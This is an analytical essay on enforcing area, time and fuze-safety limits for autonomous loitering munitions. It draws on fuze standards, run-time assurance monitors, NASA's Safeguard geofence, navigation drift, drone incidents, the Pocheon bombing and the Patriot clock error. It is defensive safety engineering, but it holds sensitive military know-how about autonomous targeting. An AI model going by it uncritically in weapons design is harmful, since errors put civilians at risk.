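Janow's *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board* defines a fuze's safety features as independent if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the others. The features must also respond to different physical conditions. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different, presumably because the same event produces both. The board prefers the fuze to have sensors separate from those that guide the munition. Raw measurements may pass through the guidance computer, but if that computer processes them, it becomes part of the safety system and the developer has to certify it as such.

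Checks on engagement limits would be independent of the target-recognition model only if position and clock readings reached them without passing through the model, and the model could not alter the stored limits. A failed check must also block the attack by withholding a signal that the dive or the warhead needs. If it only sent the model a warning, the model would still control whether the attack goes ahead.

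*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less strict rule than the fuze board's, though for self-driving cars. It represents the software as a graph whose arrows show where a fault in one function can spread to another. Two functions count as independent if no path connects them, even if both use the same sensor. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using a learned model's output, but the paper proposes conditions under which this would be acceptable. This approach makes cars less likely to stop unnecessarily. For a munition, the fuze board's stricter rule seems better, because missing an attack is usually acceptable.

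A second computer running the same area check protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the code, and twenty munitions with the same code may all make that mistake on the same day. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

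### Run-time assurance

Many engineers now pair a complex controller with a simpler system that takes over when the controller is about to break a safety rule, having given up trying to prove that the controller will always behave well. This approach is called run-time assurance. In May 2016 such a system saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

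The pilot in this case was the complex controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common form of this approach, the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a complex, capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides when to switch between them. Engineers have to verify only the safe controller and the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the first controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach for systems with learned parts that are too complex to verify completely.

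In the radar-hunting munition, run-time assurance would let the complex software plan the search, compare signals and propose targets, while a small monitor stored the permitted area and half-hour window and blocked any attack outside them. Developers could update the recognition model without having to prove again that the area check works. This is probably the strongest technical argument for engagement limits, because the guarantee does not depend on how capable the model is or how strangely it behaves.

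But a munition is a difficult case. First, the monitor needs something safe to switch to. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a munition that circles will run out of power with a live charge on board. Its safe controller can only postpone the danger until a self-disarming mechanism makes the charge safe. Second, the monitor can enforce only rules that it can check by simple means. An earlier design by the group behind *Synergistic Simplex* uses a laser scanner and a fixed algorithm to detect obstacles that a car's learned software has missed. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, but it does not identify it. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything solid, but a munition has to hit one kind of object and not another, and there is rarely a simple way to verify which it is facing.

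A monitor also needs to avoid false alarms. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". A munition's users would feel similar pressure to loosen a monitor that often blocked good attacks, especially if they had lost people to a radar that it stopped the munition from attacking.

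### The fuze standard

The fourth condition in the rule has the best-established numbers. MIL-STD-1316 is the US military's safety standard for fuzes. Revision F dates from 2017, and SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) lists it as current after a review in February 2023. The limits below come from the previous revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a US Army briefing, gives the same figures.

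| Period | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Until a tube-launched munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

No one can test a million fuzes to check the rate in the first row, so engineers calculate it from the ways parts can fail. When an accident requires two safety features to fail together, they multiply the probabilities. Two features that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If a single cause, such as overheating, disables both features once in 10,000 uses, the true rate is about a hundred times the calculated one. Revision F therefore requires at least two independent features that minimize such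 shared failures, according to *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012). Designers must also isolate the control of those features from the munition's other processes. Anything they cannot isolate, including software, must itself meet the fuze standard.

Redington describes a useful shortcut for cases where a reliable safety device can block an unwanted outcome. Analysts may assume that the complicated software feeding into the device fails every time. If the total risk is still low enough, they do not need to analyse that software. This resembles run-time assurance, though fuze engineers were combining independent safety features long before anyone used that term.

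The device can sense that the munition has been launched, however, but not what it is about to hit, so it cannot block an attack based on the target. The standard's failure rates apply until the munition reaches safe separation or friendly forces no longer need protection. The Army board defines safe separation as the distance at which a member of the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has an even chance of breaking bare skin. The standard gives no comparable figure for a civilian near the target.

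A loitering munition could therefore meet the standard and still search for its entire half hour with an armed warhead. If designers delayed arming until the area and time conditions were met, the device would also protect people along the route to that area. Once armed, however, it would not correct a mistake about the target. If the software always failed, as Redington assumes, the munition would then make a wrong attack every time.

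### When an input is missing or doubtful

So far each condition has been either true or false, but a munition that has lost its position cannot determine whether it is inside the permitted area. A careless programmer might write "attack unless the munition is outside the area", which gives the same result as "attack only if the munition is inside the area" when the position is reliable. When the position is unknown, the first rule permits the attack and the second forbids it.

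The software first has to detect that something is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues mention two common methods, watching for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and checking that incoming values are reasonable. If a munition flying at 40 metres per second appears to have moved 5 km in one second, the position reading is wrong. Small, gradual errors are harder to catch. A briefing published by NDIA, the US defence industry association, lists hazards for armed unmanned systems, including a system in an "indeterminate or erroneous state" and the difficulty of knowing when a system may be unsafe.

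When a munition cannot confirm its position, its designer can have it stop, ask an operator or continue. Stopping is safest for people near the target, but it wastes munitions, and an enemy who can make the position uncertain can prevent attacks. An operator may have more information, but the fault that left the munition without a position may also have cut its radio link. Continuing means relying on an estimated position. This may be acceptable for a few seconds in the middle of the permitted area, where a small error cannot put the munition outside it, but is less acceptable near the edge or as more time passes.

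Directive 3000.09 allows the first two choices when a weapon cannot stay within its limits, but contains no specific rule for a weapon that cannot determine whether it can. A cautious reading would treat the two cases alike. A munition could also respond differently at different stages of flight. While it is searching, it can keep flying without attacking in case its position fix returns. Late in a dive, breaking off may send it into a house beside the target, so the planner should decide beforehand whether breaking off or continuing would be worse.

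A default target needs as much thought as the original one. The Golden Horde bombs had a preset location to hit if every other option failed, which was sensible on a test range. On farmland, such a location would be safe only while it stayed empty, and nobody would be checking whether it had.

The right default when a component fails depends on what the machine does. The F-16 system does not intervene, which leaves the pilot in control. A munition has no pilot to take over, so its monitor should block the attack when it loses an input.

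### Changing the limits after launch

In May 2021, two F-16s released six Golden Horde bombs together over New Mexico, according to AFRL (2021). DefenseMirror's *AFRL successfully completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that one aim of the test was to send the bombs a new, high-priority target from a ground station while they were in flight. The same kind of link could carry new boundaries for the attack area, a later deadline for attacking or an order to stop.

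Some of these changes are more dangerous than others. Calling off an attack or shrinking the box only removes possible strikes that the commander has already judged acceptable. Extending the time or adding a radar type allows new strikes. Moving the box 3 km east does both, and the staff may not have looked at the new ground. It would make sense to let any operator with a link stop the munition, but to require the commander's approval and a new look at the area for any change that allows new strikes.

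The directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate functions, and protection against interference by "unauthorized parties" that matches the possible consequences. It does not specify who may do what. Making the munition easy to stop has a drawback, because a false order to stop would help the enemy. But a false order to widen the limits could kill people whom the original limits protected, so the system for widening limits should have much stronger protection against false orders.

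Before launch, a designer could also fix an outer boundary that no later message can change. An operator could then move the 4 by 4 km box anywhere within, say, a 10 by 10 km area. The monitor would enforce the outer boundary even if someone sent the wrong coordinates, but the staff would have to examine 100 square kilometres beforehand instead of 16. If they did not have time, they would have to keep the outer boundary close to the original box and accept that a radar might drive beyond it.

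## The engagement area

Checking whether a position is inside a square box takes only four comparisons, but the area a commander wants searched is rarely square. It may follow a bending valley or an angled front line, or have a village in the middle. Most published work on describing such areas to an aircraft and keeping it inside them concerns civil drones, where engineers call this geofencing. One of the best documented systems is NASA's Safeguard, a small onboard unit that tracks the drone's position and can cut the drone's power before it leaves the permitted area.

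### Describing the area

The engagement area is usually described as a polygon, with its corners listed in order and joined by straight lines, the last corner to the first. Safeguard adds a floor and a ceiling altitude to each polygon and requires that its sides do not cross, as Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Each flight has one "stay-in" region, which may contain many "stay-out" regions. A planner could use the same method to outline the valley with a dozen corners, then exclude the village and a clinic on the road to it.

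A corridor is a long, narrow polygon along a route. For the radar hunter, it could run from the launcher to the valley, and inside the corridor the munition may fly but not attack. The height band needs more thought for a munition than for a drone, because the munition has to dive below it to hit a target on the ground. A floor of 300 metres keeps the munition clear of trees and pylons while it searches, but the floor has to lapse when the dive begins.

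### Inside or outside

Software can check whether a point lies inside a polygon by drawing a straight line from the point to somewhere far outside the area and counting how many sides the line crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works because each crossing switches between inside and outside, and the far end of the line is known to be outside. Suppose the permitted ground is shaped like a horseshoe and the munition is between the two arms. A line drawn sideways crosses one side as it enters an arm and another as it leaves, so the count is two and the munition is outside, even though it has permitted ground on both sides.

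This method is called ray casting. A second method, winding numbers, can be pictured as an observer at the point watching someone walk once around the boundary. The observer makes one full turn if the point is inside, but if it is outside, the observer's left and right turns cancel out. Safeguard uses both methods, according to Young, Dill and colleagues in *SAFEGUARD*.

The two methods agree on any polygon whose sides do not cross, but can disagree on others. For example, the middle of a five-pointed star drawn without lifting the pen is outside according to the crossing count, because a line outwards crosses two sides, but inside according to the turn count, because the observer turns around twice. A disagreement can therefore indicate that someone entered the corners in the wrong order.

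NASA's engineers wrote the main functions in formal logic and proved many of their parts correct, though Dill and colleagues considered a complete proof of ray casting quite difficult. The proofs assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds, so the team tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the code and the formal version disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to a side. Such rounding errors hardly matter if the munition stays many metres from the boundary. The boundary test is probably the most trustworthy part of an area limit. Serious errors are more likely to come from its inputs, the munition's position and the corners of the polygon.

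### Flight, sensor and warhead

"Inside the area" can refer to where the munition flies, where its sensor points or where its warhead takes effect. If a munition flies at 1,000 metres with its camera tilted down at 45 degrees, the camera films the ground a kilometre ahead, so it picks up objects outside the area well before the munition reaches the edge. A radio receiver can detect a radar much further away. If the warhead explodes 20 metres inside the edge, fragments will land on both sides of it.

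Boulanin and colleagues list limits on where a weapon operates separately from limits on its effects. Only the effects matter to people just outside the engagement area, so a limit on where the weapon flies does not protect them on its own. Limiting where the sensor looks helps more, because the software cannot select an object outside the sensor's view. This is practical for a camera but hard for a receiver that picks up signals from all directions.

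The expected point of impact remains the best position to check, but this requires the munition to estimate where the target is. A single receiver measures the direction of a radio source much more accurately than its distance. Even a one-degree error in direction moves the estimate about 50 metres sideways at a range of 3 km, and the error in distance may be several times larger. The munition also calculates the target's position from its own, so any error in its own position carries over to the estimate.

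### The margin inside the line

If the commander's order forbids harm outside the box, the munition has to enforce a smaller box. On each side, the gap between the two should be at least:

*position error + turning or stopping distance + warhead radius*

The figures in this example are invented. With good satellite navigation, the munition's position estimate can be off by up to 10 metres. The munition flies at 40 metres per second, takes one second to react and needs another 160 metres to turn, so it travels 200 metres before it has turned. Its warhead is dangerous out to 50 metres. These distances add up to a margin of 260 metres on each side. Even when everything works properly, the 4 by 4 km box therefore shrinks to 3.48 by 3.48 km, which cuts its area by about a quarter, from 16 to about 12 square kilometres.

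Adding the three distances is cautious, because the worst cases seldom occur together. But a munition that breaks off a dive near the edge and then hits the ground while it is turning would need the whole margin. The same margin extends outward from a stay-out region, so the forbidden zone around a village has to be larger than the village.

### Half an hour without satellites

When a munition loses satellite navigation, it can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates its position by measuring every turn and acceleration since the last known position. Small measurement errors add up, so the estimate drifts away from the true position. Good aircraft equipment typically drifts 1 nautical mile (1.852 km) an hour, which adds about 0.93 km of error after half an hour. Moving each side of the box inward by 0.93 km leaves a square of about 2.15 by 2.15 km, or 4.6 square kilometres.

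| Minutes since the satellite signal was lost | Drift | Area left of the 16 sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 km | 11.4 sq km |
| 20 | 0.62 km | 7.6 sq km |
| 30 | 0.93 km | 4.6 sq km |
| 45 | 1.39 km | 1.5 sq km |
| 60 | 1.85 km | 0.09 sq km |

After about 65 minutes no area is left. The table allows only for drift. Adding the 250 metres for turning and for the warhead reduces the area left after half an hour from 4.6 to about 2.7 square kilometres. A stay-out region reduces the area further. If a village 400 metres across lies in the centre of the box, drift alone widens the forbidden zone around it to about 2.25 km across after half an hour, leaving the munition four small corners with a combined area of less than half a square kilometre.

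Even these figures are optimistic. Manufacturers commonly quote drift as a typical error, often one that the equipment exceeds half the time. If 0.93 km is such a figure and the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin that covers 95 per cent of cases is about 1.9 km, which would leave a square roughly 150 metres wide. Cheap munitions may also drift much faster, since most drones carry what Young and colleagues call a "lower-grade" inertial unit, chosen for low weight and cost. Drift starts when the signal disappears, so a munition that loses the signal on the way to the box will already have drifted by the time it arrives.

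A munition can reduce the drift by matching camera pictures to a map, but it then depends on more complicated software. Otherwise the planner can shorten the search or draw a larger box. A 10 by 10 km box keeps about 66 per cent of its area after the same half hour, compared with 29 per cent for the smaller one. Poor navigation therefore gives planners a reason to draw larger engagement areas, which are harder to study beforehand.

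### NASA's Safeguard

On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and flew into protected airspace around Washington. Dill and colleagues use this case to show why a drone needs a boundary that does not depend on its autopilot. Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it usually shares a computer and sensors with the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. Their system, Safeguard, is a separate unit built on the Simplex architecture, with the autopilot as the complex controller.

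Safeguard sets three boundaries for each region. The hard boundary is the actual limit. The terminate boundary is inside it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary is further in, set back from the limit by an operator-chosen multiple of that distance. A faster drone would travel further after losing power, so Safeguard keeps recalculating both inner boundaries during the flight. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone back. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the motors, opens a parachute or forces a landing.

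In one test, NASA flew a drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangle while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done. Young and colleagues report no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, a drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a road junction marked as forbidden. It backed away at the warning line three times. The later approaches were slower, so the drone got closer before each warning. The engineers then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the junction.

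A later team prepared Safeguard for a competition and flew it 48 times, for about four hours in total. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) report in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* that it actually cut a drone's motor power twice. The first time, the team had planned to send the drone towards the south-western boundary, but it shot upwards when its operator switched it to automatic flight, then descended without holding its position and drifted west on the wind. While the safety pilot was trying to regain control, Safeguard cut the power and the drone came down inside the boundary. This is perhaps the best evidence for the system, because the malfunction was unplanned.

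The first drone travelled about 18 metres sideways as it fell, and the second, whose flight went as planned, travelled about 15. These distances were about 6 and 3 metres more than a simple calculation for a falling object predicted. The team attributed the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still spinning. They estimated a worst-case fall of about 21 metres, then allowed an extra 10 metres for winds of up to 15 knots. Adding a 21-metre margin around the planned 50-by-50-metre flight area requires a region 92 metres square, so the drone can use only 30 per cent of it. This share is almost the same as for the munition after half an hour of drift, although this drone flew at only 5 metres per second and had a working satellite signal.

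These tests show that the method works, but not how often it would fail. Even 48 flights without an error would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 per cent.

### What carries over to munitions

A munition could use the boundary test, the separate unit and the speed-dependent margin with little change, though the margin would have to be much larger and cover the warhead as well as the falling aircraft. Ending the flight is harder, because cutting the motors does not make a warhead safe.

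The competition version of Safeguard ended the flight if its navigation was in doubt, meaning that either of its two position sources failed or that they differed too much. But both sources relied on GPS satellites, so they could make the same error and still agree. Young and colleagues had tested a better arrangement that used a network of small radio transmitters on the ground as the second source. That is possible on a test range, but a commander cannot set up transmitters around a valley that the enemy holds.

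NASA also flew close to buildings to weaken satellite reception, but nobody was trying to mislead the drone. In the war in Ukraine, both sides expect interference, and the record is much worse.

### A munition that is wrong about its position

Interference with satellite navigation can drown out the signal or replace it with a false one. When the signal is drowned out, the receiver reports no position, and the munition can switch to its inertial estimate with a growing margin for error. A false signal is more dangerous because the receiver still reports a position, but an incorrect one.

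On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, but it had also admitted the drones were its own. Stray Ukrainian drones had also crashed in the Baltic states in March, and one had hit a power plant's chimney.

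The incidents continued through the autumn. On 18 October a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside. Ukraine apologised and said Russian interference may have diverted the drone, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. One warning to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people.

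These drones were flying to targets in Russia and were not known to be searching for their own, so they are evidence about navigation rather than target selection. They do show that interference can cause errors far larger than any practical margin, since a planner can take 1 km off each side of a box to allow for drift but cannot take off 40 km.

Whether an area limit would have protected Rēzekne depends on what went wrong inside the drones. If they had drifted off course but still calculated their position correctly, a rule against exploding in Latvia could have disarmed them. If their computers had wrongly calculated that they were in Russia, the rule would not have disarmed them. It is unclear from Sybiha's statement which happened.

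One defence is to compare the satellite position with the inertial estimate. If they differ by more than drift can explain, the munition should treat its position as unknown. This check can catch large errors, but the margin has to cover the smaller ones. Where interference is likely, it would therefore be prudent to apply the inertial margin from the start of the search, even while the satellite receiver seems to be working.

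The same difficulty affects a proposal from Romania. Ukraine lost control of four naval drones, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, and one of them exploded in the port of Constanța the next day, 5 June 2026 (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). Romania's interim defence minister, Radu Miruță, then suggested that Ukraine program such drones to blow themselves up if they lose their link and stray into Romanian waters. The drones would first check that they were not near critical infrastructure (Moldovan, 2026, *Radu Miruță*).

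A geofence would treat Romania's waters as a stay-out region, with smaller regions inside it where the drone must not explode. This could work if the drone has lost only its radio link, but the same interference may well also stop it from determining its position. It then could not determine whether it was in Romanian waters or how close it was to the port.

### An operator who enters the wrong area

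On 6 March 2025 two South Korean KF-16 fighters dropped eight bombs outside a training range at Pocheon, about 40 km north of Seoul. Early reports counted 29 injured, but the city later put the number at 52, including 38 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing* (2025). Pilots flew the aircraft and released the bombs, so no autonomous weapon was involved. But the error began in planning software similar to the software that would hold a munition's engagement area. The investigation shows in detail how several people missed it.

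The day before the flight, one pilot read out the coordinates and the other typed them into the planning computer. According to Asia Business Daily's *Air Force*, the latitude should have included 05 minutes, but the pilot entered 00. Neither pilot checked the entry. A minute of latitude is about one nautical mile, so the error put the target roughly 9 km too far south.

The planning system automatically calculated an altitude for the location that the pilots had entered. They replaced this figure with the 2,035 feet in the training plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Air Force Friendly Fire Incident*. They might have found the mistake if they had asked why the two numbers differed.

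The pilots had another chance to catch the mistake when the cartridge that should have carried the data to the second aircraft failed to save it. The second pilot typed the coordinates again, this time correctly, so the two aircraft now had different targets. Comparing them would have exposed the mistake at once, but nobody did. The Korea Herald's *Pilot failed to check coordinates 3 times in fighter jet bombing accident* reports that the first pilot noticed in the air that the flight path differed from the one in the practice flights but went ahead in order to arrive on time. The second pilot had the right target but concentrated on keeping formation and releasing the bombs at the same moment as the leader.

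A similar error would move the radar hunter's entire box 9 km south, onto ground that nobody had examined. Following the civil standards that Safeguard uses for boundary data would not necessarily reveal the error, because those standards are largely meant to ensure that data is good enough for its purpose and has not changed since it was created.

After the accident, the South Korean air force told pilots to confirm the coordinates with each other before the final attack and assigned a controller on the ground to verify them. Once a munition has been launched, there may be no one who can do either, so these checks have to happen before launch. The two pilots had entered the coordinates separately and didn't notice that their entries differed, which suggests that a computer should compare two separate entries. Planning software could also compare the ground height at the entered location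 with the height in the order, and stop until someone explains any mismatch. In flat farmland, though, the heights might match even if the location is wrong.

A fixed outer boundary would catch this error, provided a second person enters it from the commander's order. A 4 by 4 km box in the centre of a 10 by 10 km area can move only 3 km in any direction before it crosses the outer boundary, so a 9 km shift puts it completely outside. If the planner's software builds the outer boundary around the mistyped corners, both boundaries will move south together and the check will not detect the error.

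## The time window

The time window is the easiest of the three engagement limits to enforce, because a munition can measure time more reliably than position. Good inertial navigation drifts by nearly a kilometre in half an hour, while a cheap quartz clock that runs fast by one part in 100,000 gains about two hundredths of a second. The right length for the window is harder to choose, because it depends on how fast the staff's knowledge of the area goes out of date.

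### Four clocks

Four kinds of time limit can apply to an attack. The first is the time of day. In the running example, the order might permit attacks from 14:00 to 14:30. The commander may choose the opening time so that a friendly patrol can leave the valley first, and the closing time so that the search ends when there is no longer a reason for it. The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying an object changes as the fighting around it changes. If the radar matters mainly because friendly aircraft will cross the valley at 14:20, destroying it at 15:00 may achieve much less.

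The second clock counts from launch and guards against different mistakes. If an operator enters local time into software that uses universal time, a time-of-day window will open hours early or late, but a timer that starts at launch will still be right. If the crew launches 40 minutes late, the timer will shift the whole search 40 minutes later, but a time-of-day window will still close on schedule. A munition can use both clocks and stop when either runs out.

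The third clock measures the time since a person last saw the area. It starts when a camera takes the picture or a patrol leaves, not at launch. If a drone photographs the area 20 minutes before launch, and the munition takes 10 minutes to get there and searches for 30 minutes, the picture is 30 minutes old when the search begins and an hour old when it ends.

The fourth limit is endurance, the time until the fuel or battery runs out. The weapon cannot operate beyond it, even if the other limits would allow it to. But nobody chooses it to suit the particular area of attack, and it varies with wind and temperature. If the battery lasts ten minutes past the end of the window, endurance will not prevent an attack during those ten minutes.

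### How knowledge of an area goes out of date

The third period, from the staff's last look at the target to the strike, matters most for civilians, because the harm depends on who is near the target when the munition strikes, and the last look is the staff's best evidence of that. According to the ICRC, the changes that can overturn a commander's judgement become larger and more likely as the area grows, the operation lengthens and the situation becomes less stable. It wants users to keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

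Some information about a target area stays accurate much longer than the rest. A house seen in an image will probably be there next month, but a parked lorry may leave within the hour, and a family on foot may walk out of view in minutes. A soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. This is one reason the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons should not target people at all.

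Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argued in October 2025 that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because that is the last moment when a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the weapon's search for a target is part of the attack. That fits the broader reading of "engagement" in Directive 3000.09, although the ICRC's view does not bind the Pentagon.

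### The chance that somebody arrives

Suppose that the munition is hunting army lorries instead of radars, and that civilian lorries resembling them sometimes drive into the box. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one enters during a given period is:

*P = 1 − exp(−λT)*

Here λ is the average number of arrivals per hour, T is the length of the period in hours, and exp(−λT) is the chance that no lorry enters. This formula comes from dividing the period into many short slices, each with a tiny chance of an arrival. The chance that every slice stays empty is the product of the chances that each one does, and this product approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

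If an average of two lorries arrive an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 63 per cent in half an hour and 15 per cent in five minutes. The chance of a wrongful attack is lower, because the munition would still have to find the lorry and mistake it for a military one.

The figures also assume that somebody saw the box free of such lorries just as the search began. If the last picture is instead half an hour old and each lorry stays for 15 minutes, any lorry that entered in the 15 minutes before the search will still be there when it starts. T then has to include those 15 minutes.

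| Length of search | Fresh look at the start | Last look half an hour earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 49% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 78% |

If the area has been checked just before the search starts, cutting the search from 30 minutes to five removes about three quarters of the risk that a civilian lorry will be there at the same time as the munition, but with an old picture the same cut removes little more than a third. A short window therefore reduces the risk much less if nobody looks at the area shortly before it opens. For lorries that stay only 15 minutes, a picture taken half an hour earlier is no more informative than one taken the day before.

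### Convoys and evacuations

Real vehicles don't arrive at a steady rate or independently of one another. Suppose that the lorries still average two an hour but travel in convoys of ten, with one convoy every five hours on average. The chance that any lorry enters during half an hour falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, but the average number of lorries stays the same because each convoy brings ten. A planner who looked only at P would think this valley much safer than the first, which could be a serious mistake if the commander is launching twenty munitions.

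An evacuation distorts the estimate more, because it changes λ itself. The ICRC warns that a weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If 60 such trucks an hour start coming down the valley road, the chance of at least one arrival in five minutes rises from 15 to over 99 per cent. A traffic count from an ordinary week would not reflect this increase. The fighting that gives the commander a reason to launch may also make people flee, so the count is likely to be least reliable when the staff needs it. The first explosion may put more people on the road while other munitions are still searching.

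### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the air base there but did not engage the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a time calculation that grew less accurate the longer the battery ran.

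After the radar detected a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside that patch of sky. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted them to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the value it stored was too small by about one part in a million.

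| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the predicted position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Scud would be outside the patch that the computer examined. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that this error should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong in the same proportion, the difference between them is wrong by only a millionth of its value. But when programmers adapted the Patriot for use against fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program and missed others. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer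 cancelled.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the predicted patch had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later it told users that "very long run times" could cause trouble. It did not say how long, although it could have worked out the limit of about 20 hours from the Israeli data. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to matter, since the Army had designed the system to work for only a few hours in one place. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

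In a half-hour search, an error of one part in a million comes to less than two thousandths of a second, which is too little to matter. The Patriot's remedy points to a more relevant danger, because restarting the system set its clock back to zero. If a munition briefly loses power and its launch timer also restarts from zero, it gains another half hour that nobody approved. The designer can prevent this by storing the deadline where it survives a restart, and by treating the window as closed if the munition cannot recover the correct time. The vagueness of the Patriot office's message is also a reason to state any maximum running time as a number, preferably one that the software enforces.

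### Minutes, hours and months

The formula also shows how little civilian traffic there can be if the window is long. If the area starts with no civilian lookalikes in it, and a commander accepts a 5 per cent chance that at least one enters while the weapon is active, the average gap between arrivals has to be about 19.5 times the length of the window.

| Weapon | Window | Average gap between arrivals |
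|---|---|---|
| Brimstone missile in flight | About 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Loitering munition in the running example | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Sea or air patrol weapon (invented figure) | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Mine | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Mine | 120 days | 6.4 years |

The two periods for mines come from a 1996 treaty protocol, which sets deadlines for some scatterable mines to destroy themselves and, if that fails, to go dead. A quiet farm track might meet the ten-hour figure at night, but hardly any road in use would meet the figures for mines. A patrol weapon could perhaps meet its figure over empty sea, but not over a shipping lane.

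Armed forces leave some autonomous weapons switched on for long periods, particularly those that defend ships and bases. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, many stay in one place, and some armed forces put up barriers to keep civilians out. When an operator is watching, little time passes between a person's last check of the situation and an attack, however long the weapon has been running. Mines usually have no such supervision, and the ICRC says that armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and with unacceptable consequences for civilians. Several of the 1996 protocol's rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine, so that person has to consider everyone who might come past for as long as it works.

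### Renewing the window

A commander who wants a long search without a long time window can set a short window and renew it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 allows this but does not require the operator to look at the area again. If the operator extends the search without looking again, their information about the area becomes more outdated as the search continues.

A fresh look at each renewal substantially reduces the number of lorries that enter unseen. If somebody looks only at the start of a half-hour search, and the attack is equally likely at any time, that look is on average 15 minutes old when the attack happens. At two lorries an hour, an average of half a lorry will have entered unseen. If somebody looks every ten minutes, the average falls to a sixth of a lorry. The operator can also refuse to renew if a lorry has appeared. The radar hunter cannot provide the new picture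 itself, because its receiver would not detect a silent lorry or a farmer. The picture would have to come from a second drone over the valley or a patrol within sight of it.

A munition should stop searching when its time window ends unless somebody renews the window by radio, so it should also stop if the link is down. This would end some of the attacker's searches early. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link works for 70 per cent of renewals. A half-hour search in three ten-minute windows needs two renewals, so only 49 per cent of munitions would complete it. An enemy who jams the link could cut most searches to ten minutes, which gives commanders a reason to ask for the full half hour at launch.

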